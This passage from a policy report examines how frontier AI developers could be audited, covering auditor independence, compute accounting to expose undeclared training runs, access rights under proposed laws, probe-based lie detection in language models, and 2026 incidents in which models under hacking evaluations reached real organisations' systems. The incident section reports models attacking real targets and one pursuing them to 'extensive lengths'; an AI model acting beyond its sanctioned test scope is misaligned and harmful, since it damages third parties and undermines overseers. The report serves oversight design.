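Two other studies used outcomes that are easier to interpret. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found no link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later corrected their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audit, two services that Congress had just barred auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor corrected their accounts less often, which suggests that knowledge from tax work may improve an audit. Corrections were somewhat more common among companies that paid their auditors for other, unspecified services.

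All four studies are observational. Companies choose which services to buy, and a well-run company may prefer to get tax advice from its auditor. Also, a correction happens only if somebody discovers the error, so a lenient auditor's clients may look better than they are.

These results are a reason not to assume that every extra job corrupts an AI audit. Compliance and adequacy overlap heavily, so one body could learn useful things from auditing both. But an accounting firm has many clients and can lose one without serious harm, while a safety auditor may have only five possible clients. Corrected accounts can also show, years later, that a financial auditor was too lenient, and safety audits have no established equivalent. Relying on the more reassuring results would be unwise when a bad safety audit is so hard to detect.

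### Joint audits in France and Denmark

Since 1984, France has required two auditors for companies that publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole group of companies. Denmark required two for listed companies from 1930 until the end of 2004, then let companies choose. These rules have let researchers compare countries, pairs of auditors, and Danish companies before and after the change.

*Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) compared pairs of auditors at French listed companies. Companies with two of the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, had smaller unexplained accruals that raised reported profits than companies with one Big Four firm and one smaller firm. The result may reflect the kind of company that hires two large firms. The study also can't show whether two auditors are better than one, because every company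 in it had two.

André, Broye and colleagues (2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where one auditor is normal. French companies paid more for their audits, but their unexplained accruals were not significantly different in size. Countries differ in many ways besides the number of auditors, so the Danish change is a better test. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) followed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and also found higher fees with joint audits and no significant difference in unexplained accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2014) found that Danish companies switching to one auditor paid less at first, but only where one of the two earlier firms had dominated the audit. The discounts did not seem to reflect lasting savings.

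Unexplained accruals are a crude measure of audit quality, and Denmark has a small stock market, so a modest benefit from the second auditor could have gone unnoticed. A large benefit would probably have shown some sign. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) offer a possible explanation with a mathematical model in which pairing a large firm with a small one can reduce the quality of the evidence, because each firm leaves some of the effort to the other.

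This research is most relevant when two bodies rule on the same question, as they might under the FRONTIER Act. It suggests that duplication by itself raises costs more reliably than it improves quality. It is less relevant to dividing different questions among different experts, which joint audits don't attempt. Joint auditors also share the work and sign one opinion, whereas a compliance auditor and an IVO would each collect their own evidence and report separately, so each would have less room to rely on the other's effort. However, AI has a much smaller pool of competent auditors, so requiring two for every developer would leave fewer to replace a bad one.

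### Could the financial auditor also audit safety?

If OpenAI or Anthropic lists its shares, the SEC's rules would probably allow its financial auditor to carry out its compliance audit too. Rule 2-01's list of banned services includes management tasks and legal services, but not an independent audit of a safety framework. The company's audit committee would have to approve the work in advance, and the company would have to disclose the fees.

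The firm could report that the developer broke its framework, but it could not run the safety programme or decide which model to release, because those are management tasks. It could not argue the developer's side before a regulator. It also could not give advice that only a licensed lawyer may give, so auditing compliance with a statute would need more care than auditing compliance with the developer's own rules. Even permitted work could fail Rule 2-01's general test if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt the firm's impartiality.

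Staff would also have to meet stricter conditions. The rule bars partners and managers who spend ten hours or more on non-audit work for a client from owning the client's shares. A safety specialist who still owns shares in a developer they used to work for might therefore be unable to lead this work at the developer's accounting firm, even if a less strict rule for AI auditors would let them keep the shares and disclose them.

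The FRONTIER Act would also require the firm to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, which it could acquire by hiring specialists. SEC rules forbid most business relationships between an auditor and its client, other than professional services and ordinary purchases. For example, PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and a firm with such an agreement would have difficulty auditing OpenAI's accounts at all.

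A safety failure can lead to lawsuits and lost revenue that belong in the accounts, and a firm that audits both safety and finances would be more likely to notice if the developer described the same incident differently to investors and to safety staff. But the firm would risk losing both sets of fees if it reported a serious safety breach, and the financial audit might pay far more than the safety work. If a developer appoints one firm for both, a separate partner should sign the safety opinion, and that partner's pay should not depend on the financial audit fee.

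An accounting firm would find it much harder to become the developer's IVO, because IVOs must be independent of the whole AI industry and the largest firms earn money from advising AI companies and installing their products. Unless the regulations are lenient about such income, these firms are more likely to carry out compliance audits and leave assessments of adequacy to specialists.

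## How several auditors can see the complete evidence

In this hypothetical example, a developer's accounts show that it bought 100 units of computing for training last year. Its technical records list training runs that used 85 units. The financial auditor matches the 100 units to invoices and payments and finds the accounts accurate. An evaluator tests the models from the listed runs and finds nothing alarming. The compliance auditor confirms that the developer carried out every test its safety framework requires for those runs. Each of the three finds its own files in order, but none notices that 15 of the purchased units are missing from the technical records.

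The missing units may be machines that stood idle, or they may be a training run that the developer did not declare. If one unit is 10²⁵ operations, the gap is 1.5 × 10²⁶, enough to train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. To find out which explanation is right, the auditors would need quite ordinary records from one another:

- The evaluator needs the total amount of computing bought, and the location of the machines, from the financial auditor. Without a total, it can't tell whether the list of runs is complete.
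- The financial auditor needs the evaluator's logs of when the machines ran. It has its own reason to want them, because machines that nobody uses may be worth less than the accounts state.
- The compliance auditor needs both figures. If the logs show the missing machines at work, it can ask who approved the job and why the framework's tests did not apply to it.

Low electricity bills and empty job logs would suggest that machines were idle. If thousands of linked chips were heavily used for months and no listed model accounted for that use, auditors would have reason to suspect an undeclared training run.

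A gap can also come from comparing different units, because accounts are in dollars and technical records are in hours or operations. Suppose the developer spent $200 million and the auditors assume that one chip costs $2.00 an hour. They will conclude that the developer bought 100 million hours. If the average price was really $2.35, it bought only about 85 million, and the apparent gap of 15 million hours comes entirely from the wrong price.

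Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. They write that a gap may mean that a company doesn't fully understand its own activities or that it is trying to mislead its auditors. They consider the work technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing on trust. They do not expect an auditor to detect an undisclosed run even at AAL-2, where it receives records of how the company allocated its computing. An auditor could detect major undisclosed runs at AAL-3 and relatively small ones at AAL-4.

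This may be too pessimistic about AAL-2. Comparing two totals takes little effort and could expose a developer that had left a run off the list, though it would not expose one that had falsified its logs.

### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues list about 40 kinds of access that a developer could give an auditor. Most fall into five groups. The example adds a sixth, computing bills, which has no entry of its own in their list.

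| Evidence | What it includes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The version customers use, versions with few safeguards, internal calculations, weights | What a known model can do | Whether other models exist |
| Training and test records | Logs of runs, earlier versions of a model, test questions and scores | How the developer built and tested a model | Whether the records are complete |
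| Decisions | Release approvals, board minutes, email threads, risk assessments | Who knew what, and when they decided | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Managers, engineers, directors, informal conversations | How a process works in practice | Matters that staff do not know or will not discuss |
| Incident reports | Internal reports, user complaints, warnings from outside researchers | Where safeguards have failed | Failures that nobody noticed |
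| Computing bills | Invoices, cloud contracts, electricity bills | How much computing the developer paid for | What it used the computing for |

An evaluator needs a version of the model with few safeguards because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model refuses to answer questions about viruses, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked on those questions but not how well the model could have answered them. The evaluator also needs the version that customers use, to test whether the safeguards work.

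Bills are useful because a supplier issues them. A developer could fairly easily leave a training run out of its own logs, but to hide the cost it would also need to deceive its financial auditor or persuade the supplier to help. Brundage and colleagues also recommend comparing public documents with private ones, randomly sampling logs, and giving employees a protected way to report omissions. They want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes.

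### How much model access is worth

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from this access and whether more data or computing power could replace it.

In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see of a model and estimates what the auditor wants to know. They varied three resources:

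1. **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe saw only the model's answers. It then received the numerical scores behind the answers, and after that the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the model's calculation. It received the layer nearest the answer first and worked back towards the question.
2. **Data.** This was the number of questions put to the model, or the number of recorded exchanges with it.
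3. **Computing power.** This was the size of the probe.

They trained and tested the probe 64 times at each combination of the three resources, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If one curve passes through both a point with much access and few questions and a point with little access and many questions, an auditor can make up for having less access by asking more questions, with no loss in performance.

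The answer depended heavily on the task. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and allowed the probe 4 to 100 questions. With a reasonably large probe, more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

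In another task, the probe had to detect a developer that replaced the model's real response to a question with its response to a similar question that produced the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that the probe would rate a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the answers, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of questions. The numerical scores added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the answer 0.06, and the layer nearest the question 0.05. The middle layer and questions beyond about the first 100 per model added almost nothing.

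The last task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe learned from recorded exchanges in which the models answered honestly or lied on instruction. Access to one hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 exchanges. With access to one layer, it scored 0.92 after training on only 100 exchanges and 0.98 after training on 3,000.

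These scores were for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. For other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, probably because the probe became too specialised. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 may be a better guide to a real audit than 0.99.

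The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the third used recorded exchanges rather than a live audit. A better probe might also do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not represent every audit task. They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing together for each audit purpose, which seems sensible even if the exact figures differ in other audits.

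Their results also help an auditor decide what to ask for. If a developer refuses full access to a language model, the auditor could reasonably settle for one hidden layer and many exchanges. If the auditor suspects that the developer is falsifying the answers, it should not accept more questions as a substitute for access. But extra exchanges can make up for limited access only with models that the auditor knows about. No number of questions to the listed models would reveal the missing 15 units. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to documents and logs, but they did not test either.

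### Access rights in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act gives the compliance auditor a right of access to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for its work. The independent verification organization (IVO) has a similar right, and a developer that denies access to either is subject to the bill's daily penalties.

An auditor could make a good case that computing invoices are reasonably necessary for a compliance audit, even if the developer objects that its safety framework deals with models, not purchases. The bill requires the framework to apply to each of the developer's frontier models, and the auditor can't confirm this without checking that the list of models is complete.

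The compliance auditor and the IVO would work under different security limits. A developer may restrict the compliance auditor's note-taking, forbid it from copying, keeping or removing materials, and require it to read them on the premises. The developer may do this to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The clause does not require the restrictions to be reasonable or proportionate. But restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and may protect only trade secrets and confidential business information.

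A ban on note-taking would do little harm if the auditor only had to compare two documents in the same room, but it would be a serious obstacle if the second document were in another auditor's office. The ban would also make the audit hard to check later, because a reviewer could not see what the auditor had relied on.

IVOs and compliance auditors also have different rules on scope limitations, meaning anything that kept an auditor from evidence it needed. An IVO must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. A compliance auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, but no clause expressly requires it to report what the developer withheld. It may have to do so anyway, because the bill requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing practices, and financial auditors have long-standing rules on missing evidence. Adding a sentence to the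 bill that requires compliance auditors to report withheld evidence would remove the doubt.

Even a clear duty would not have helped in the example. An auditor can report that a developer refused to show it a file, but it can't report a missing file it never knew about. It would help more to require every report to state the total against which the auditor checked its evidence, so that readers could see that one auditor had worked from 85 units and another from 100.

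The bill lets the two auditors see each other's conclusions. The compliance auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish under the Act, including the IVO's report. The IVO can ask for the full compliance report, which the developer must keep. But neither auditor has an express right to the other's notes or underlying evidence, or to anything from the developer's financial auditor.

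### Reusing reports in California

California's SB 813, by contrast, is meant to reduce duplicate work. The text on GovBuddy directs the state's Government Operations Agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports, audits and assessments that an organisation prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, if they also meet California's requirements.

This provision covers only the section under which the agency designates IVOs. An organisation that has already documented its methods for another regulator could probably submit the same documents in California, but the provision does not give one auditor access to another's evidence.

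If a later law extended reuse to audits of developers, reusing reports would save time and let fewer people see secrets, but it would also repeat any gap in the original report. A report that covered 85 units for one regulator would still cover only 85 when a second regulator accepted it, and the second regulator might be less likely to notice the gap because it had not set the scope. A reused report should therefore state its original purpose, the period it covers and the total against which the auditor checked its evidence.

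### How accountants share an audit

Accountants have long dealt with divided evidence, because one large company may own hundreds of others in dozens of countries. The main international rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use. The lead auditor, which the standard calls the group auditor, may ask other firms to examine parts of the group but remains responsible for the whole opinion.

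Before accepting the job, the lead auditor must decide whether it can reasonably expect to get enough evidence, and must obtain management's agreement to provide all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. If management's restrictions would prevent the auditor from giving any opinion, the auditor must refuse the work or withdraw. If the law prevents it from doing either, it does what work it can and states that it is unable to give an opinion.

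During the audit, the lead auditor has to:

1. check that the other auditors are competent, independent and willing to cooperate
2. tell them about risks and connections elsewhere in the group that might affect their part
3. obtain their findings, including suspected fraud, breaches of law, weak controls and signs of management bias
4. decide whether to examine their working papers as well
5. do or commission more work if theirs is inadequate
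6. tell the company's board about any limits on the audit's scope.

The lead auditor must also check that the accounts include every company in the group, which is similar to checking that a list of training runs is complete. It must set a lower limit for acceptable errors in each part than in the whole, because small errors add up. In an AI audit, if five auditors each checked one data centre and ignored an unexplained 3 units as too small to matter, together they would miss 15 units.

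The working papers must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and why. An AI auditor who was not allowed to take notes could not meet this standard.

The public report must not mention the other auditors unless the law requires it. If it does mention them, it must state that the lead auditor remains fully responsible. Readers therefore know who is responsible, but they may not learn who did most of the work.

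In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, lets a lead auditor instead divide responsibility with another firm. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, the lead auditor's report must name the other firm and disclose how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets or revenue. The other firm must confirm that it is independent and properly licensed and that it has followed PCAOB standards. If the lead auditor has doubts about the other firm's qualifications or work, it must itself examine the part that firm audited, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

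Even when the lead auditor divides responsibility for a company with other firms, it has to make sure that one of the firms tests how the company's parts fit together, including any transactions between them.

CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reported that such divisions are fairly rare. More often, the lead auditor supervises the other firms and takes responsibility for their work. According to RSM's *PCAOB amends requirements for audits involving other auditors*, the lead auditor must then check the other firms' skill and independence and tell them in writing about the risks it has identified in the part of the company they audit.

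Dividing responsibility would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A report could state that a security firm had examined two data centres holding 30% of the developer's computing, much as a financial audit report states the share of assets another firm audited. Tests for biological risks are harder to separate, because the danger from a model's biological capabilities depends on its safeguards and on who can switch them off. If the lead auditor disclaimed responsibility for those tests, its own conclusion would be incomplete.

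Having a lead auditor may not be enough. The SEC staff's *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors* (March 2023) reported continuing shortcomings in how lead auditors planned, supervised and evaluated other firms' work, even when the firms belonged to the same international network. Some lead auditors had relied on affiliated firms that played a substantial role in the audit but had not registered with the PCAOB.

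The statement came before the stricter American rules, which cover financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024 (CAQ, 2024), so it doesn't show how well those rules work. But financial auditors had already been sharing work for decades when the statement was made, so a new profession is unlikely to share work well from the start.

### Four ways to bring the evidence together

Developers may still have good reasons to use separate auditors, such as preventing an auditor from judging its own work. The evidence can then be brought together in four ways.

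| Remedy | Completeness | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Good if it checks the totals itself | One firm's bias can affect the whole opinion | Moderate; one team sees a lot |
| Duty to exchange findings | Poor if auditors exchange only problems, better if they also exchange totals | Good, if each reaches a first view alone | Low |
| Common evidence store | Good for what the developer puts in | Separate judgements, but possibly of the same false data | High without strict controls |
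| Regulator receives every report | Limited by what the reports contain | Free of the developer's fee, but open to political pressure | Moderate; one office holds reports on every developer |

**A lead auditor** would be responsible for finding gaps between the other auditors' work. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have this role for its own subcontractors, but not for the compliance or financial auditor. The IVO would be the natural choice to lead the safety work because it has the widest mandate and must report limits on its access. It should not lead the financial audit, which needs different skills and has its own rules, but it could compare the developer's computing bills with the training records.

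The disadvantage is that a developer would need to win over only one firm. A lead auditor could also rely on the other firms without properly checking their work, as Deloitte did at Parmalat. The other firms could keep some independence if they were allowed to publish a disagreement, or at least send it to the regulator.

Under a **duty to exchange findings**, each auditor would keep its own mandate and opinion but tell the others what it found. This would cost little and need no new institution. However, a duty to report only problems would fail in the example, because none of the auditors found one. They would also have to share basic facts about what each had examined, including how much computing and which models, sites and dates.

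Auditors who exchange conclusions too early may copy one another. If one is confident that the missing machines were idle, another may stop looking. To prevent this, each could write down a provisional view before seeing the others' and explain any later change. The duty to share would also have to override confidentiality terms in the auditors' contracts, or a developer could use them to block the exchange.

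With a common evidence store, the developer would place its training logs, test results, approvals and invoices in one secure system, and each auditor would see the parts it needed. This would stop the developer from giving two auditors different versions of the same document. If the system also recorded every change, the developer could not secretly alter a log after an auditor asked about it.

But auditors would see only what the developer had chosen to deposit. An undeclared run would be missing from both the store and the list, and would go unnoticed unless someone compared the store's contents with bills obtained directly from suppliers. Auditors who relied on the same false records would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look more reassuring than it should. The store would also be an attractive target for thieves. Storing records about a model but not its weights would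 make a theft much less damaging.

A regulator that receives every audit report could compare different developers, which no single auditor can easily do. If 15% of one company's computing were unexplained, compared with 2% at the others, the regulator would know which company to question. A regulator also has less to lose than an auditor from annoying a developer.

The FRONTIER Act would partly achieve this. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports from both of a very large developer's auditors and could request an IVO's supporting materials. Developers would also report critical safety incidents and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The yearly statement a developer must file with the Under Secretary covers its identity, offices, owners and contacts, but not how much computing it bought, so an official could have every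 document the bill requires and still not know about the missing 15 units.

The cheapest useful way to address the gap in the example is probably to require auditors to exchange totals and to have a lead auditor sign a comparison of computing bought with computing used. The regulator would receive this comparison along with the reports. It would need to cover every large site and supplier and explain any difference above an agreed size. A common store could follow once developers and auditors had agreed on how to run one securely.

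### Whether wider access would spread secrets

Developers can reasonably object that every additional person who sees a secret might leak it. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is about 4.9% with 50 people and 0.5% with five. The same auditors may also work for rival developers and unintentionally carry ideas between them. Even ordinary use of a model carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which outsiders extracted training data through the kind of interface customers use.

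However, most of the auditors' comparisons do not require the most sensitive secrets. To find the missing 15 units, an auditor needs invoices, machine hours and a list of runs, but not the weights, the training data or the methods behind a new model. These records are still commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate the size of the next model, but the financial auditor already sees many of them. Five people could examine the weights while a larger team worked with totals.

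The lie detection results also suggest that an auditor may not always need maximum access. If the first hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit, a developer has a fair argument for withholding the rest, at least for that task.

Companies in other industries already share secrets under controlled conditions. Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where a "clean team" may examine confidential documents in a "clean room" but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work at the developer's offices on secure computers. Newer techniques let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, but only on small models that no customer was using.

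Brundage and colleagues also mention compartmentalisation, in which different auditors examine different parts of a company. This limits how much any one person can leak, but it is also why the auditors in the example missed the 15 units. If auditors work this way, at least one person has to see the totals from every compartment.

The FRONTIER Act's restrictions on notes could also be made less damaging. Auditors could write their notes on a system that never leaves the developer's building, where the developer cannot read, change or delete them. A later reviewer could read the notes there. This would protect the developer's secrets almost as well as a ban on note-taking and preserve the evidence behind the audit opinion.

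## Contracted evaluators and other contractors

Companies that the developer has hired hold some of the evidence an auditor needs. These contractors are either contracted evaluators, which test models under an agreement with the developer, or suppliers, which provide things that the developer's safety depends on, such as isolated computer systems for running tests, training data, cloud computing and security. An auditor has to examine the suppliers' work as part of the audit. If a cloud company stores the model weights, for example, an auditor can't judge how well the developer protects them without looking at the cloud company too.

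An evaluator's results can be outside evidence about a model if the evaluator had no part in making what it tested, but a supplier's assurance about its own product is not, even if the supplier is honest.

According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, also recommends safeguards against misuse. If a developer adopts one of those safeguards and Irregular then tests it, Irregular is judging its own advice. Irregular also builds the systems in which its tests run. Its scores may be good evidence of how well a model can hack, but someone else has to check whether the test system was properly isolated and whether the safeguard was a good one.

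The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes three jobs that an outside assessor can do:

1. **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work, by repeating tests, reviewing the methods, or examining whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions.
2. **Robustness.** The assessor applies its own methods, or tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would.
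3. **Supplementation.** The assessor lends the developer expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal assessment.

A firm that supplements the developer's team has helped produce the developer's assessment, so it can't later confirm that assessment as an outsider. The Forum says developers may combine these functions. If a developer states only that a third party tested its model, readers can't tell whether the third party challenged the developer's conclusions or helped write them. Developers could easily fix this by stating the third party's function each time.

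### The Irregular cases

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had reached the systems of real organisations during hacking tests that Irregular ran. The models were supposed to attack practice targets on an isolated network, but the network was connected to the internet.

| Developer | What its models reached | Made public | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular |
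| OpenAI | One website | Early August | Irregular's misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | One outside service | Early August | A misconfiguration in Irregular's test |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September | The same issue, according to Irregular |

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular itself confirmed its involvement in Google's case. Irregular had no part in two other incidents that summer. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute was running the test in which an Anthropic model acted against real software developers.

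Irregular was responsible for the set-up. It explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a target company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. They normally check for such overlaps, but missed this one because few people knew of the domain. Internet access was "unintentionally made available", and in a few runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise.

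The developers also bear some responsibility. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that developers switch off a model's safeguards for these tests to measure its raw ability. A developer that hands over a model in that state has good reason to check for itself that the test is isolated. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that the two sides may have understood the test differently. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with the customer.

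It is less clear who found the fault. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic discovered its cases in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest breach, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Both accounts could be true, because Irregular also says it took action after working with one of its customers. Most likely, Anthropic found the problem and Irregular then traced it to other customers, but neither company has confirmed this.

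These accounts all come from the companies involved. Irregular investigated its own test system, and Anthropic reviewed its own records. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Reuters, the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps.

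An outside investigator would have been useful in the Irregular cases too, because the accounts differ on what the incidents show about the models. Irregular says they reveal nothing particularly notable about any specific model's abilities or behaviour. This is plausible for ability, since Irregular says the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. But Martin writes that Anthropic described one of its models as going to "extensive lengths". IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* adds that, according to Anthropic, its latest model stopped pursuing the target once it recognised that it had reached the real internet. If one model stopped and others carried on, their behaviour differed in a way that matters for safety.

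Irregular blames its own set-up, which makes its explanation more credible in one respect. The explanation also suits the developers that pay Irregular, because a badly configured test is less alarming than a model that misbehaves. It concentrates on one incident and does not cover the harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in one of Anthropic's cases.

The public learned about the problem slowly. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed its case six weeks later. Irregular says it timed its own account to follow its customers' public comments, out of respect for their processes. A contractor would normally do this for its clients, but Irregular knew about all four cases and let each developer decide when the public heard about its own.

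Irregular says it has disabled the faulty test, reviewed its logs, made sure the affected organisations were notified, and begun expanding its manual checks. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that Irregular gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

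### Embedded evaluators

Irregular saw each developer's model but little of the company behind it. An evaluator embedded in the company would see much more. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose conflicts of interest.

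Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their release and talk to employees. This access could let them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which an evaluator with access only to a finished model can't do.

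Faculty's job also includes testing models and their safeguards. If Anthropic used the test results in its own risk assessments, Faculty would be supplementing Anthropic's staff and could not give an outside opinion on the same assessments. Using separate teams for testing and review would reduce this problem, but having another body check any assessment that relied on Faculty's tests would be safer.

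Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

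The two companies announced the partnership before they had settled how it would work. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could examine and how they would report their findings. In October it told Reuters that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to working with it.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture earns money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. A report by Faculty that Claude was unsafe could therefore reduce sales in other parts of Accenture, and a report on Claude's hacking abilities would be directly relevant to Cyber.AI.

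This is a substantial commercial tie. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One condition was that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture almost certainly does not meet that condition. It would also struggle to meet the rules for auditors of American companies' accounts, which forbid most business relationships with a client.

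Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a partnership between Accenture and OpenAI, similar to the one with Anthropic and announced a few days earlier. Having both partnerships may make Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it also gives Accenture a stake in both companies' success, and so a reason to avoid findings that would make its customers wary of AI in general.

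The evaluation fees could also become important. Anthropic's share of the planned investment averages $200 million a year. Neither company has said how much Accenture would receive, but a quarter would be $50 million a year, close to the $52 million Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000. Accenture's own investment creates a further incentive, since it will probably pay off only if developers keep hiring Accenture as an evaluator.

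None of this shows that Faculty's judgement will be biased, and Accenture has more staff and more experience of how businesses use AI than a small nonprofit does. But if Anthropic wants outsiders to rely on Faculty's findings, Accenture should at least publish what it earns from Anthropic, keep its sales staff away from the evaluation, and not tie the evaluators' pay to sales of Claude. A body without such commercial ties should test the abilities that Accenture's products use.

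### Working for one developer at a time

An embedded evaluator will learn trade secrets that a rival would want. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. They have also discussed having the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work.

The bar's effect depends on whether it applies to people or firms, and Reuters' description could mean either. If it applies to people, a Faculty employee working at Anthropic could not also work at OpenAI, but a colleague could. This would prevent the most direct leaks with modest drawbacks. A determined colleague could still pass on secrets inside the firm, so the teams would need separate files and managers.

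A bar on firms would protect secrets better, but it would make an evaluator depend on a single developer for all its embedded work. A specialist firm with no other income would far exceed the EU's 15% threshold for financial auditors' fees from one client. It might hesitate to publish a finding that could end its only contract. A consultancy like Accenture could accept the bar much more easily because it has thousands of other clients. The bar would therefore favour large consultancies, which are also the firms most likely to sell the developers' products.

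There may also be too few competent firms to bar each one from working for more than one developer. If six developers each want an embedded evaluator and only three firms are competent, the bar would leave three developers without one. It would also conflict with Anthropic's current deal with Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will work with other AI developers in similar roles.

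Firms that work for several developers can compare them. Irregular could connect the four cases because all four developers were its customers. But all four were affected because they shared a contractor, so using the same firm everywhere also carries a risk. It would be reasonable to let firms serve several developers, apply the bar on doing so to individual staff instead, and add a waiting period of perhaps six months before someone moves from one developer to another.

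Having employees observe the evaluators seems worse. Staff may not speak frankly about a skipped test in front of a colleague who reports to management, and the developer would learn which questions the evaluators were pursuing. Checking documents before they leave the building would protect most secrets without anyone listening to the interviews.

### Rules that reach contractors

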